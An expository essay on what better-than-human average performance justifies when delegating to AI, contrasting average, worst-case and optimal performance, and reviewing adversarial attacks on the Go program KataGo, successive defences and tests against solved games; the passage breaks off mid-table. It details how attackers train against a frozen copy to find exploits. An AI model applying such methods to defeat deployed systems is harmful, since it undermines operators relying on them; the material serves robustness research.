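# What better-than-human average performance does and does not justify when delegating to AI

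## What do "superhuman", "robust" and "optimal" each claim?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now outscore skilled people at a growing list of tasks, and organisations cite such results when deciding how much to let a system do on its own. The board game Go shows why these results need careful reading. KataGo, a Go program, plays well above the strongest professionals. Yet Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent that beat KataGo in more than 97% of games at settings where the program is otherwise superhuman. That opponent plays badly enough to lose to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned its strategy from the game records and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based bot on a public server, without computer help.

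These facts are compatible because KataGo's reputation rests on its average results against the opponents it normally meets, while the attack concerns its result against an opponent who has prepared for it. We can't infer much from either fact about how far its moves fall short of the best possible ones. People often use "superhuman" to mean that a system is better than humans on average, robust to adversaries and optimal, although these three claims support different decisions about how to use it.

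To delegate to a system is to give it the authority to decide or act, within limits, on someone's behalf. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue that responsibility and accountability have to move along with the authority, which separates delegation from merely dividing a job into pieces. They think the arrangement should also depend on features of the task, including its criticality (how bad failure would be), its verifiability (how hard it is to check the result) and its reversibility (whether anyone can undo the effects). None of these features measures how well the system performs, so the same accuracy might justify letting a system draft emails freely but supervising it much more closely when it sends them.

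Oversight covers the means by which people check, correct, restrict or stop a system after delegating to it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) treat it as a deliberate activity that someone has to assign and staff, and judge it by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. A radiologist who corrects an AI-written report exercises oversight in real time. A developer who watches for declining accuracy across many reports, and retrains the system, exercises it over weeks. A compliance officer exercises it by enforcing legal and contractual duties. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) defines oversight more narrowly. Its overseer stands outside the default decision process and can intervene without taking part in every case, so a radiologist who must sign every report is part of that process rather than an overseer. The disagreement is partly about terminology,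 but it matters when counting safeguards, because a routine signature and an independent power to halt the system guard against different failures.

### The claims as formulas

Let p stand for a system's policy, its rule for turning situations into decisions, and x for a situation: a scan, a stretch of road, an opponent. A scoring rule u(p, x) gives the result of using p in x, with higher numbers better. (Where luck plays a part, u is already an average over the luck.) The system's average score is

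J(p) = E[u(p, x)], with x drawn from D.

E is the expected value, and D is the distribution of cases, meaning which cases arise and how often. A system p has superhuman average performance when J(p) > J(h), where h is the human reference, the people the system is compared with on the same cases and under the same scoring rule. The claim therefore depends on the system, the human reference, the cases and the scoring rule, and changing any one of them can reverse it.

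Robustness puts a minimum where the average was. Let A be the set of inputs or opponents that an adversary can reach with a stated budget and stated access to the system. The worst-case score is

W(p) = the minimum of u(p, x) over all x in A,

and the system is adversarially robust if W(p) stays above some acceptable level. Most of the content lies in the choice of A. Wang, Gleave and colleagues let their attacker run KataGo's neural network on any position, but not read the network's internal weights, and in play the attacker could only place stones or pass, like anyone else. Had they let it choose KataGo's moves, it would have won trivially and nobody would have learned anything.

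Games allow a sharper measure, because there one can ask how well any strategy could do against its worst opponent. Suppose a player has to write down a strategy in advance, including the odds with which it randomises, and hand the paper to an opponent, who then picks the most damaging reply. The minimax strategy is the one that leaves the player best off after that reply. What it guarantees is the value of the game:

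v* = the maximum over p of the minimum over q of u(p, q),

with q ranging over the opponent's strategies. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in a finite two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, announcing the strategy first costs nothing, provided that both sides may randomise. Exploitability is the shortfall from this guarantee:

e(p) = v* − the minimum over q of u(p, q).

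Two programs can be equally exploitable even when one is much better than the other. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) compares a chess program that always resigns with a strong one that loses to a single clever line of play. A perfect opponent beats either of them every time, so both are maximally exploitable. The paper suggests also measuring how much training an attacker needs to find the winning line. For someone deciding whether to rely on a system, the amount of training needed can matter more than whether a weakness exists, at least until somebody publishes the winning line.

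A policy is optimal for a stated objective if no available alternative does better on that objective. If the objective is the average score, p is optimal when J(p) is the maximum of J over the available policies. If the objective is the worst case, the optimal policy maximizes W instead, and it is usually a different policy. A claim that a policy is optimal is therefore incomplete unless it names the objective. In games that computers have solved, the standard is perfect play, which *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) defines as choosing an optimal move from every legal position, as determined by an exact solver. The paper reserves "superhuman" for results that exceed human play or strong practical baselines, and a program can reach that level while still making suboptimal moves.

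### Rock-paper-scissors

Rock-paper-scissors is simple enough that we can calculate all of these quantities by hand. Suppose a win scores +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and a population chooses rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%. A player who always chooses paper beats rock in half the games and loses to scissors in a quarter, for an average of 0.50 − 0.25 = +0.25 a game. Against the same population, always choosing rock averages 0 and always choosing scissors averages −0.25. Any mixture of the three earns a weighted average of those figures, so no strategy does better than always choosing paper, which makes it the best response to this population.

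If the player now chooses each option with probability one third, a win, a draw and a loss are equally likely whatever the opponent does, so the average result is 0. This is the only minimax strategy, and the game's value is 0. No opponent can exploit the strategy, but it also gains nothing on average against any opponent, including one who always plays rock.

| Strategy | Average against the population | Worst case | Exploitability |
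|---|---|---|---|
| Always paper | +0.25 | −1 (against always scissors) | 1 |
| Rock one third, paper two thirds | +0.17 | −0.33 | 0.33 |
| The population's own mix | 0 | −0.25 (against always paper) | 0.25 |
| Each option one third | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Against the people in the example, always playing paper is superhuman on average, and it is optimal if the objective is to win as much as possible from them. But it is also four times as exploitable as they are. Choosing each move at random with equal probability is optimal for the worst case, but no better than human on average.

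A player can also choose a strategy between these extremes. Playing one third rock and two thirds paper, as in the table row, keeps two thirds of the available gain at one third of the exploitability. The trade-off can be even better in richer games. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) computes strategies for Leduc hold'em, a miniature form of poker, by assuming that the opponent follows a predicted pattern with some probability and otherwise plays freely. With that probability set at one half, the strategy against one flawed opponent captured 46% of the best response's gain and had 6% of its exploitability. Before playing a strategy, the method computes its worst-case expected loss and discards the strategy if that loss exceeds a limit set by the user. A wrong prediction about the opponent can still reduce the player's winnings, but the expected loss stays within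 the limit.

The 50–25–25 population is invented, and real people are harder to beat. In *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (Wang, Xu and Zhou, 2014), 360 students played 300 rounds each and on average chose rock 36% of the time, paper 33% and scissors 32%. Always playing paper against those frequencies would earn about 0.04 a game, and only until opponents noticed.

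The result changes drastically when opponents can notice a pattern. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) matched strategies against 43 programs over games of 1,000 rounds. Most of the programs were entries in old tournaments, and many study their opponent's past moves. Always playing paper lost by an average of 613 points a game, uniform random play broke even, and the best tournament entry, Greenberg, won by 288. No program in the collection beat Greenberg by more than about 4 points on average, so a strategy can have both high average returns and low measured exploitability. But measured exploitability is only a lower bound, because it covers just those 43 opponents and a better attacker can raise it. Training new attackers against each program separately raised the average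 loss they could inflict from 316 points to 420.

### Which claims imply which

An average cannot be lower than its smallest term, so if every case in D is also in A, then W(p) ≤ J(p). In that case, a proven worst-case score above the human average also establishes superhuman average performance. Guarantees that strong are rare outside small or formally specified problems.

A low average failure rate does not imply a low failure rate on every kind of case. A system that fails 1% of the time may fail every time on a kind of case that makes up 1% of the total. How much this matters depends on the deployment distribution, the mix of cases the system encounters in use, which may differ from the mix in its tests. If no kind of case is more than k times as common in use as in testing, and the system handles each kind as it did before, its failure rate in use is at most k times the tested rate.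 When k is 2, a good test record is still quite informative. But an adversary who finds a kind of case the system fails on can present it repeatedly, so the limit on k no longer holds.

Minimax strategies offer a stronger guarantee, within limits. In a two-player zero-sum game, an exact minimax strategy has zero exploitability by definition. If the game is symmetric, or the players take turns on each side, its value is zero, so no one, including a world champion, can expect to come out ahead against the strategy. An approximate minimax strategy weakens this guarantee by at most the size of the approximation. But a minimax strategy may not beat people by the largest possible margin, or at all. In rock-paper-scissors, every reply to uniform play does equally well, so people can't make mistakes against it. In poker they can make many, and a minimax player profits from them without trying to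 find them. This is why, as Li and Huang note, equilibrium strategies could underlie the superhuman poker programs of the past decade while still winning less than they could against weak opponents.

The guarantee also requires two sides with opposed interests. Lanctot and colleagues cite Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation among several players, as a case with no clear definition of an optimal strategy. Diagnosis and driving fit this condition even less, since the patient and the other road users are not trying to make the system fail. One can still compute a worst case for these tasks, but minimising it without considering anything else leads to odd choices, such as keeping a car parked because that makes a crash least likely.

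A system that is optimal for the average score does at least as well as any human reference on the same distribution, provided the people have no options or information that the system lacks. A program might use everything in a scan and still do worse than a doctor who has examined the patient. A system can also beat people without being optimal. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) cites a set of doctoral-level science questions on which specialists average about 70% and leading models had reached 85–88%, still at least 12 points short of full marks.

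### Which people, which cases, how much computing

A car can be called "superhuman" for outperforming the average driver, a diagnostic program for outperforming five radiologists, and a Go program for beating the world champion. The driving standard is lower than the Go standard, because the average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, while the champion is the best human player. Even with the same five radiologists, the standard could be their mean score, their best member or their majority vote, and a program can beat the mean while losing to the vote.

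*TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems choose research experiments, shows how many choices go into one comparison with humans. Its 24 experts each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading up on the field before starting. At least two of them attempted each task, under equal limits on time and computing, and the best attempt is the reference. That is a higher standard than the experts' average, though the best of two attempts is easier to beat than the best of twenty would be. The experts were not allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. This keeps the comparison between people and machines clean, but an employer deciding what to delegate may want to know how the system compares with an expert who has AI tools.

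Researchers have complained about loose comparisons between people and machines for years. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan and Togelius, 2019) concluded that there is no completely fair way to compare people and programs at a game. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) found no real evidence for the claims then being made that language models were superhuman, because faults in the tests favoured the models. It did not conclude that people were better, either. One response is to ask for fuller reporting. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting AI evaluations, calls for the number of human participants, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them and what resources they had.

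Romero and colleagues propose comparing AI with humanity as a whole instead of convenient samples of graduate students or online workers. On their scale, a question's level is −log_B(s), where s is the share of the world's population that would answer it correctly and B is a base they estimate from test data. If B were 10, a question that one person in a hundred could answer would be at level 2. The scale makes scores from different tests comparable, but it relies on a language model to extrapolate from the people who took the tests to everyone else. Another drawback is that decisions about delegation require a comparison with whoever would otherwise do the work, such as the radiologists at a hospital, rather than with the world's population.

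The mix of cases can matter as much as the people in the comparison. Suppose a program is right on 98% of routine scans and 70% of difficult ones, while specialists are right on 94% and 85%. If nine scans in ten are routine, the program is more accurate overall, at 95.2% to the specialists' 93.1%. At a referral centre that sees equal numbers of each, the same specialists would be more accurate than the same program, at 89.5% to 84%.

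Part of the argument over Go is also about which opponents to count. A forum essay, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, denies the label to programs that strong humans can beat. It adds that most readers could not beat them, since the man who did was a 6-dan amateur, roughly the equal of an international master in chess. Wang, Gleave and colleagues keep the label because they estimate strength from ratings and ordinary games. The two sides agree about who beats whom, but disagree about whether the average should include opponents who know the trick for beating these programs.

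Finally, p includes the computing power the system may use. KataGo chooses a move by exploring possible continuations, and it plays better when it explores more of them. Wang, Gleave and colleagues estimate that the same network plays like a weak professional with no exploration, ranks within the world's top 500 with 8 continuations per move, and becomes superhuman beyond 128. At 512, they estimate that it is more than 600 rating points above the best human player. Another Go program, described on the research group FAR AI's project page *Adversarial policies in Go*, was just short of superhuman even at 32,768 continuations per move. An operator who cuts the computing budget to save money or time can therefore end up with a system that plays only at a professional level, even if it had a superhuman record with the larger budget.

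## Can a Go program that beats every champion be made to lose?

The Go program KataGo can outplay the best professionals with modest computing power, but one specially trained opponent beats it in most games even when KataGo has tens of thousands of times more. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points beside the group are its liberties. A player who fills an enemy group's last liberty captures the group and removes it. A group that encloses two separate empty points, known as eyes, is safe because the opponent can't fill both at once. Either player may pass. The game ends after two passes in a row, and whoever controls more of the board wins.

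### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo, which David Wu released as open-source software in 2019, combines a neural network with a search. For any position, the network produces a policy (a probability for each possible next move) and a value (an estimate of the chance of winning). The search starts from the current position and follows promising moves until it reaches a position it has not evaluated. The network scores that position, and the program adds the score to the running averages of the moves that led there. Each such pass is called a visit. Later visits favour moves with high averages and seldom-tried moves with high policy probabilities. When the visits run out, the program plays the move that has done best in the search. With a single visit, it plays straight from the policy without searching.

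KataGo learned by playing against itself. Training adjusts the policy towards the moves that the search rated highest and the value towards the actual results of the games. Because the search usually evaluates moves better than the network alone, each round of training improves the network, which in turn improves the next search. After 513 V100 GPU-days of training (one V100 GPU-day is one Nvidia V100 chip running for a day), KataGo was beating ELF OpenGo, a program that had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. The version that Wang and colleagues attacked had trained for more than 15,000 V100 GPU-days.

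There were good reasons to expect this training to remove easily exploited weaknesses. The opponent in every training game plays to win, so it should eventually find any easy trick, and the network would then learn to counter it. Idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a minimax strategy, which no opponent can exploit. Wang and colleagues note that earlier research had also argued that games like Go become more transitive as players improve, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A will beat C. Search should also help, because it checks the network's initial evaluations and would find the right move with unlimited visits.

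Researchers disagreed about how convincing these arguments were. Adam Gleave, who managed the project, described the split in the discussion of *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, a forum post about the attack. He recalled that about half of the people who commented on the project beforehand thought he was extremely unlikely to find such a weakness, while the other half thought weaknesses obviously existed and saw no point in demonstrating one.

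### Practising against a frozen copy

Wang and colleagues let their attacker query a copy of KataGo that had stopped learning, without access to the network's weights. Anyone who downloads KataGo has at least this much access.

The attacker is a program of the same type as KataGo, starting from random weights. The researchers trained it against the frozen copy of KataGo because self-play would have taught it to play good Go. In this method, which they call victim-play, the attacker learns only from its own moves. It would have learned little from losing every game, so they started it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones, with more search, whenever it was winning often enough.

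The attacker also searches differently from KataGo. KataGo's search predicts the opponent's replies from its own policy, which makes sense when the opponent is a copy of itself. The attacker's search takes those replies from KataGo's network instead. A simpler version treats KataGo as if it played without search. A more accurate version simulates KataGo's whole search at every step, which multiplies the computing needed by KataGo's number of visits.

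The first successful attack exploited a technicality. KataGo was using the Tromp-Taylor rules for computer Go, which count every stone left on the board as alive. The attacker secured one corner and left stray stones in the much larger area that KataGo controlled. KataGo passed without capturing them, and the attacker then passed too, which ended the game. The attacker won because KataGo got no points for an area with enemy stones in it. This trick won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and training the attacker took 0.13% as much compute as training KataGo. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. The patch hardly affected KataGo's ordinary strength.

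Running the same procedure against the patched program produced a much more serious attack. Gleave recalled in the discussion of *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* that the team considered cancelling the training run for lack of progress. They let it continue because some of their machines were idle, and a few days later the attacker's win rate rose sharply.

The attacker's new strategy, the cyclic attack, starts with a small group inside territory that KataGo controls. KataGo surrounds this group with stones that join into a ring. The attacker then loosely surrounds the ring and fills the empty points next to it one by one. An amateur who saw this coming would save the ring, usually by capturing the stones inside it. KataGo plays elsewhere until it is too late, and loses the ring and the game.

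The attacker won all 1,000 games against KataGo playing without search, and 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. At a million visits the attacker won 82% of 50 games, and at ten million it won 72% of 50. With so few games, the true rate at ten million visits could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 83%. But a search of that size takes more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer, so it isn't a practical defence even if the true rate is 58%. Giving the attacker more than 600 visits of its own didn't help, which suggests that it doesn't win by looking further ahead than KataGo.

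Training the attacker took 2,223 GPU-days, which Wang and colleagues put at about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of a game it went on to lose, and often collapsed just one move before the capture. A supervisor who waited for that estimate to drop before stepping in would therefore have acted too late.

Wu offered an explanation in the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's network was convolutional, so each layer passes information only between neighbouring points on the board. Wu thinks it learned to count a group's liberties by relaying partial totals from stone to stone. This gives the right answer for a group shaped like a branching tree, but on a ring the totals can keep circulating, so that KataGo counts the same liberties two or three times and judges the ring much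 safer than it is. In many of the positions that KataGo misjudged, editing the position to break the ring removed the error. Wu estimated that large, vulnerable rings arise naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games, so training rarely rewards a more complicated method that handles them. He was more than 70% confident in the general account.

### Other programs and a human attacker

Without any further training, the same attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but a player that loses to amateurs should win almost no games against such programs. An experienced Go player commenting on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* thought that the attacker had memorised how KataGo tends to play. The programs misjudge the same final positions, but they choose differently among almost equally good moves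 on the way there, and may play a refutation by chance.

People transferred the idea more successfully. Kellin Pelrine, the strong amateur on the team, beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits each. He also beat a KataGo bot after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a handicap that would make a professional virtually certain to beat any opponent. Wang and colleagues report that other players have since reproduced the attack against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt. The Chinese company Tencent keeps FineArt's code private, but this did not protect the program from an attack that people had learned on a public one.

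These results form a loop. KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, amateurs beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo, so no single ranking by strength fits all four. Wang and colleagues use the loop to distinguish an adversarial policy from an opponent that is better at Go, since a better player would also beat the amateurs.

### What would count as a successful defence?

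Wu began repairing KataGo soon after the attack became public. Some of the same researchers later tested the repairs, along with two other defences, in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2025). Go programs make many imperfect moves that do no harm, so the researchers had to decide which failures should count, and they proposed three definitions of robustness.

The first, human robustness, concerns mistakes that people would not make. Suppose an all-knowing observer can hand selected decisions in a game to a person of ordinary skill. The program is not human-robust if that person, without the benefit of hindsight, would consistently and deliberately get a substantially better result than the program. The standard is demanding because the observer chooses which decisions to hand over. A real supervisor would have to recognise those decisions unaided, so failing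 the test does not show that adding a human supervisor would fix the problem.

Training-compute robustness puts a price on the attack. For a program p and a chosen win rate w, it is

R(p, w) = the minimum of C(q) over attackers q that beat p in at least a share w of games,

where C(q) is the computing spent on training q, and q may use no more computing per move than p. Any successful attack gives only an upper limit on R, because someone else may find a cheaper one. If w is one half, R cannot exceed the cost of training p itself, since a second program identical to p would win half of their games. Dividing R by p's own training cost gives a relative measure, which makes it possible to compare programs of different sizes.

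Inference-compute robustness measures how quickly a program overcomes an attacker as its search, counted in visits per move, increases. Tseng and colleagues compared this with how much extra search the program needs to overcome a copy of itself that has a fixed number of visits. If the program needs much more extra search to overcome the attacker than to overcome its copy, then searching longer does little to correct its mistakes.

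### Three defences and the attacks that beat them

Wu defended KataGo by training it on the kinds of positions it misjudged. From December 2022, 0.08% of its training games began with a cyclic attack already under way. The share grew to a few tenths of a percent as players online found more variants. The original attacker eventually stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained it for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it won 47% of games against KataGo's May 2023 network at 4,096 visits.

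Tseng and colleagues repeated the exercise on the December 2023 network, which had trained on attack positions for a year. Their new cyclic attacker won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. They also found a different kind of weakness, which the gift attack exploits. KataGo needlessly offers two stones for capture in a shape where it would normally take one stone back. Here the recapture would repeat an earlier board position, which the rules forbid, so a group that KataGo had all but captured survives. This attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, but its win rate fell sharply above about 1,000 visits.

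Wu reported in the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of these experiments, that the network's predictions for the gift positions did not change when he changed the rule about repetition. That rule almost never affects the right move, and the shape is usually harmless, so he suspects the network generalised too far from ordinary cases. The mistake shows up within two or three moves, so search corrects it more easily than it corrects the misjudged rings.

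In February 2024 Wu added positions from both of these attacks to KataGo's training. By May the cyclic attacker's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker lost all 200 of its games. But an older cyclic attacker, trained for another 293 GPU-days, learned to beat the May network with a bigger, more oblong ring. It won 75% of games against the network at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

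For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues automated this contest. They started with the undefended 2022 version of KataGo, trained it against the current attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved program, and repeated this for nine rounds. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself. The final version lost a low single-digit percentage of games to the attackers it had trained against. They then trained one more attacker in the series, which won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

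Two further attackers, which never saw the intermediate versions, won 81% and 91% of games against the final program at 512 visits. At 4,096 visits they won only 4% and 5%, so the nine rounds had made the program considerably harder to beat when it searched more. The rounds had also made it somewhat weaker in normal games, 66% of which the undefended 2022 network won against it. The program was still far above the human level, but its average performance had fallen as its worst-case performance improved.

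The third defence tested Wu's explanation. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program from scratch using a vision transformer, a network whose layers can relate distant points on the board directly, without relaying information from neighbour to neighbour. The program won two of three games against professionals, and they estimate that it is superhuman at 65,536 visits. The original attacker, trained only against KataGo, still won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After 409 GPU-days of further training, the attacker won 78% of games against it at 65,536 visits.

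Convolutional networks are therefore not the only cause of the vulnerability, although Wu's account of how they miscount may still be right for KataGo. The researchers now suspect self-play, because a program that meets only opponents with its own weaknesses may never reach the positions that would expose them. In the transformer and in a conventional network trained for comparison, vulnerability to the original attacker increased as ordinary strength increased, so someone tracking only strength ratings during training would have seen steady improvement.

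| Version of KataGo or defence | Success of earlier attacks | New attack's win rate at 4,096 visits | With much more search | Cost of training the new attacker, relative to the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence (June 2022) | – | 97% | 72% at 10 million | 10% |
| Attack positions (December 2023) | 0% for the original | 65% | 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
| More attack positions (May 2024) | 3% and 0% for the December attacks | 75% | 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
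| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Low single digits | 59% | 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% at 512 visits | – | 78% at 65,536 | 467% |

The compute figures come from Tseng and colleagues and include the training of any earlier attacker from which the new one started. Their 10% for the undefended program is lower than the original 14% because they raised the estimate of the compute used to train KataGo. The 467% for the transformer isn't reassuring, because the transformer had trained for only 563 GPU-days and most of the attacker's compute had gone into learning to beat KataGo a year or more earlier.

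All of the defended programs fail the test of human robustness, because an amateur can avoid the losing mistakes almost every time. The attack variants that beat each new defence are barely harder for a person to handle than the original attack. None of the programs showed strong inference-compute robustness against its most effective attacker either. The defences did better against some attacks. With more search, the nine-round program fairly quickly overcame two attackers that had made it blunder at 512 visits.

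### After May 2024

No published measurement covers a KataGo network newer than the one from May 2024, so the current program's vulnerability is unknown. According to the KataGo project's website, a larger and stronger type of network appeared that same month. Tseng and colleagues left it out because running it with their attack software would have taken extra engineering. In July 2026 the project released a version that supports transformers, and in August it began using them in its main training run. By November its highest-rated network was a transformer.

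The earlier transformer's defeat is a reason not to assume that this change solved the problem, but that transformer had never trained on attack positions, while KataGo's main run began including them in 2022. The ratings can't show whether it did, because they are based on about 2.1 million games between KataGo networks, none of which plays like the cyclic attacker.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* describes a network that alternates convolutional and transformer blocks, partly because programs of KataGo's type misread circular patterns. Tseng and colleagues report that this network handled a set of cyclic positions better than a convolutional network of similar size but remained vulnerable. A fixed set of positions is also an easier test than an attacker that can adapt to the network.

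Rubin (2026), in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, studied a different game, Legends of Code and Magic. It is a card game designed for AI competitions, in which players can't see each other's hands. The reigning champion, ByteRL, plays without search. An attacker trained against a frozen copy of ByteRL won about 90% of games, matching an earlier result by other researchers.

Rubin then built a program that samples possible hidden cards and searches for a good turn against them. In direct play it won between 50.5% and 56.6% of games against ByteRL, depending on what it assumed about the opponent's deck. A new attacker of the same kind, trained against this program, won only 62% of games when the program sampled 16 possibilities and 69% when it sampled 64. In a symmetrical game a perfect strategy would hold any attacker to 50%, so ByteRL fell short of perfect by at least 40 percentage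 points and the searching program by at least 12 to 19. Two programs of nearly equal strength can therefore differ widely in how easily they are exploited. Rubin tried one method of attack, and tested the program with smaller search budgets than it used under competition conditions. The study did not compare either program with people.

### Does any of this matter outside a laboratory?

One complaint about the Go attack is that the attacker could practise against a frozen copy of the program, an advantage nobody has against a human champion. A commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* compared this to querying a perfect simulation of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen millions of times, and doubted that someone who then beat Carlsen would deserve all the credit. The essay's author replied that chess players already prepare with computers, and still have to remember what they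 found and apply it at the board.

For someone deciding whether to deploy a system, credit matters less than whether an attacker could get the same access, which they could if anyone can download the program. An operator can take away some of the attacker's advantage by keeping the system private, limiting queries and updating it often. The 2024 update to KataGo made two working attacks almost useless, and Tseng and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, defences that would adapt while an attack is still being developed. However, FineArt's losses show that secrecy offers limited protection when a public system has the same flaw. The objection is correct where no one wants the system to fail, because there is then no attacker practising on a copy.

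Another reply, which is largely true, is that ordinary opponents never play this way. If large rings arise in 0.1% of normal games, losing all of them would lower KataGo's win rate by at most 0.1 percentage points. Enthusiasts and professionals used the program for about three years before anyone published the attack. KataGo's average strength is the right measure for someone who wants a practice partner or an analysis of a normal game.

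But the 0.1% figure reflects how people played before the attack was published. Players then began trying it on public servers for fun. An opponent with something to gain can aim for a ring in every game, however rarely rings occur in ordinary play. The failure's rarity also helps explain why it lasted so long, since KataGo's training seldom produced the positions that would have corrected it. A clean record against ordinary opponents is therefore weak evidence of how a system will fare against a determined one.

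A more optimistic reading is that successful attacks are taking more compute to train. Against the nine-round program, one new attacker's progress stalled after a total of 1,401 GPU-days, when it had reached only a 4% win rate at 4,096 visits. The original attacker had needed 2,223 GPU-days to win 97% of its games against undefended KataGo. Defending against a known attack also takes relatively little compute. Over the nine rounds, the defender trained for 282 GPU-days and the attacker for 5,114. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program fully, if someone can produce those attacks with less compute.

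An attack takes much less compute when it builds on earlier work. Adapting an existing attacker to the May 2024 network took 293 GPU-days, or about a month on ten V100 chips, compared with an estimated 41,511 GPU-days to train the network itself. Once a strategy is public, a person may be able to use it with almost no compute. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to reproduce one of the attacks on the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but only three to beat it at 4,096 visits with the bigger ring. He never managed the gift attack at 256 visits or more.

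A failed attack is also hard to interpret. The first cyclic attacker made little progress for hundreds of GPU-days before it suddenly improved, and Tseng and colleagues could not tell whether their stalled attacker would have done the same with more training. An operator can reasonably rely on attacks requiring a lot of resources if attackers would gain little by succeeding. If they would gain a lot, the operator needs to estimate the minimum resources an attack would require, and a failed attempt provides only a rough estimate.

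The forum essay argues that the match score should decide whether a program is "superhuman", wherever the winner's knowledge came from. But a match between KataGo and a prepared human is not quite even. Nobody has spent thousands of GPU-days training an opponent against a champion whose play was held fixed, so we don't know how exploitable the best people are. Still, amateurs reliably avoid the blunders in these games, which makes them hard to attribute to the opponent's preparation alone.

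Tseng and colleagues describe a human-robust system as consistently superhuman, which KataGo is not. KataGo's average results are still good enough for a club to use it to train its best players, but the club would be unwise to offer a large prize to anyone who can beat it.

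## How close do superhuman players come to perfect play?

The attacks on KataGo exposed particular mistakes, but they don't show how often the program errs in ordinary games. Counting errors requires knowing the right moves, and nobody knows them for most positions in Go or chess. Researchers therefore test programs on smaller games, and on endgames that computers have completely solved.

### How can anyone know the best move?

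Chess has no luck or hidden information, so every position has a fixed result if both sides play perfectly: a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) describes how computers find these results by working backwards from positions where the game is over. A position is won for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and lost if every move leads to a position that the opponent wins. Repeating this step labels every won and lost position with a given number of pieces, and the rest are draws. The result is called an endgame tablebase, and a program that has one can play these endings perfectly by looking up each move.

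Tablebases grow quickly with the number of pieces. By 2016, private seven-piece tablebases took up more than a hundred terabytes. Two volunteers later completed a free version, which revoof announced on the chess site Lichess in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*. Chess starts with 32 pieces, so the value of the opening position is still unknown.

It is sometimes possible to prove which player should win a game without knowing how. In Chomp, two players take turns choosing a square on a rectangular grid, which removes that square and everything below it and to its right. Whoever takes the top-left square loses. The first player can win on any board with more than one square. To see why, suppose the first player takes only the bottom-right square. If that isn't a winning move, the opponent has a winning reply. But any reply would also have removed the bottom-right square, so the first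 player could have made that move at the start instead. This proves that a winning first move exists but doesn't identify one.

A fuller solution gives one player a complete strategy from the starting position. It can leave out every position that the strategy avoids, so it is much smaller than a list of all positions. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) compares such a strategy to a certificate that others can check without examining the whole game. Perfect play requires a best move in every position, including those the strategy avoids. This matters if a system takes over a task halfway through, because it may inherit a situation that it would never have got into itself.

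A program can also find the best move without evaluating the position correctly. ChessBase's *Cooks and finds with 8-piece tablebases* describes a position in which a strong engine chose the only winning move but rated its side as slightly better.

Experts can overestimate how close a program is to perfect play when the game has not been solved. Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, give the example of awari, a traditional African board game. Experts had assumed that the two leading programs were almost perfect, but when researchers solved the game, they found that the programs had been choosing a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time.

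### Connect Four and Chomp

Kong and colleagues measured this gap with small programs that learned by AlphaZero's method, the combination of self-play and search that KataGo also uses. They graded the programs with exact solvers, which they call oracles. The Connect Four solver scores each move by the result it leads to and how soon that result comes. The Chomp solver gives each position s a number,

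g(s) = the smallest whole number, counting from 0, that is not g(s′) for any position s′ reachable in one move,

starting from 0 for the board with only the losing square left. The player to move loses exactly when g(s) = 0, so a perfect player in a winning position always moves to a position with the number 0.

For each game and training method, the researchers recorded 60 complete games that the programs played against themselves. They also tested the programs on a few dozen positions reached by random moves.

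| Game | Training | Moves matching the solver | Games without a mismatch | Matches from random positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | Standard | 78.5% | 0 of 60 | 33 of 56 |
| Connect Four | With solver's answers | 84.9% | 0 of 60 | 43 of 56 |
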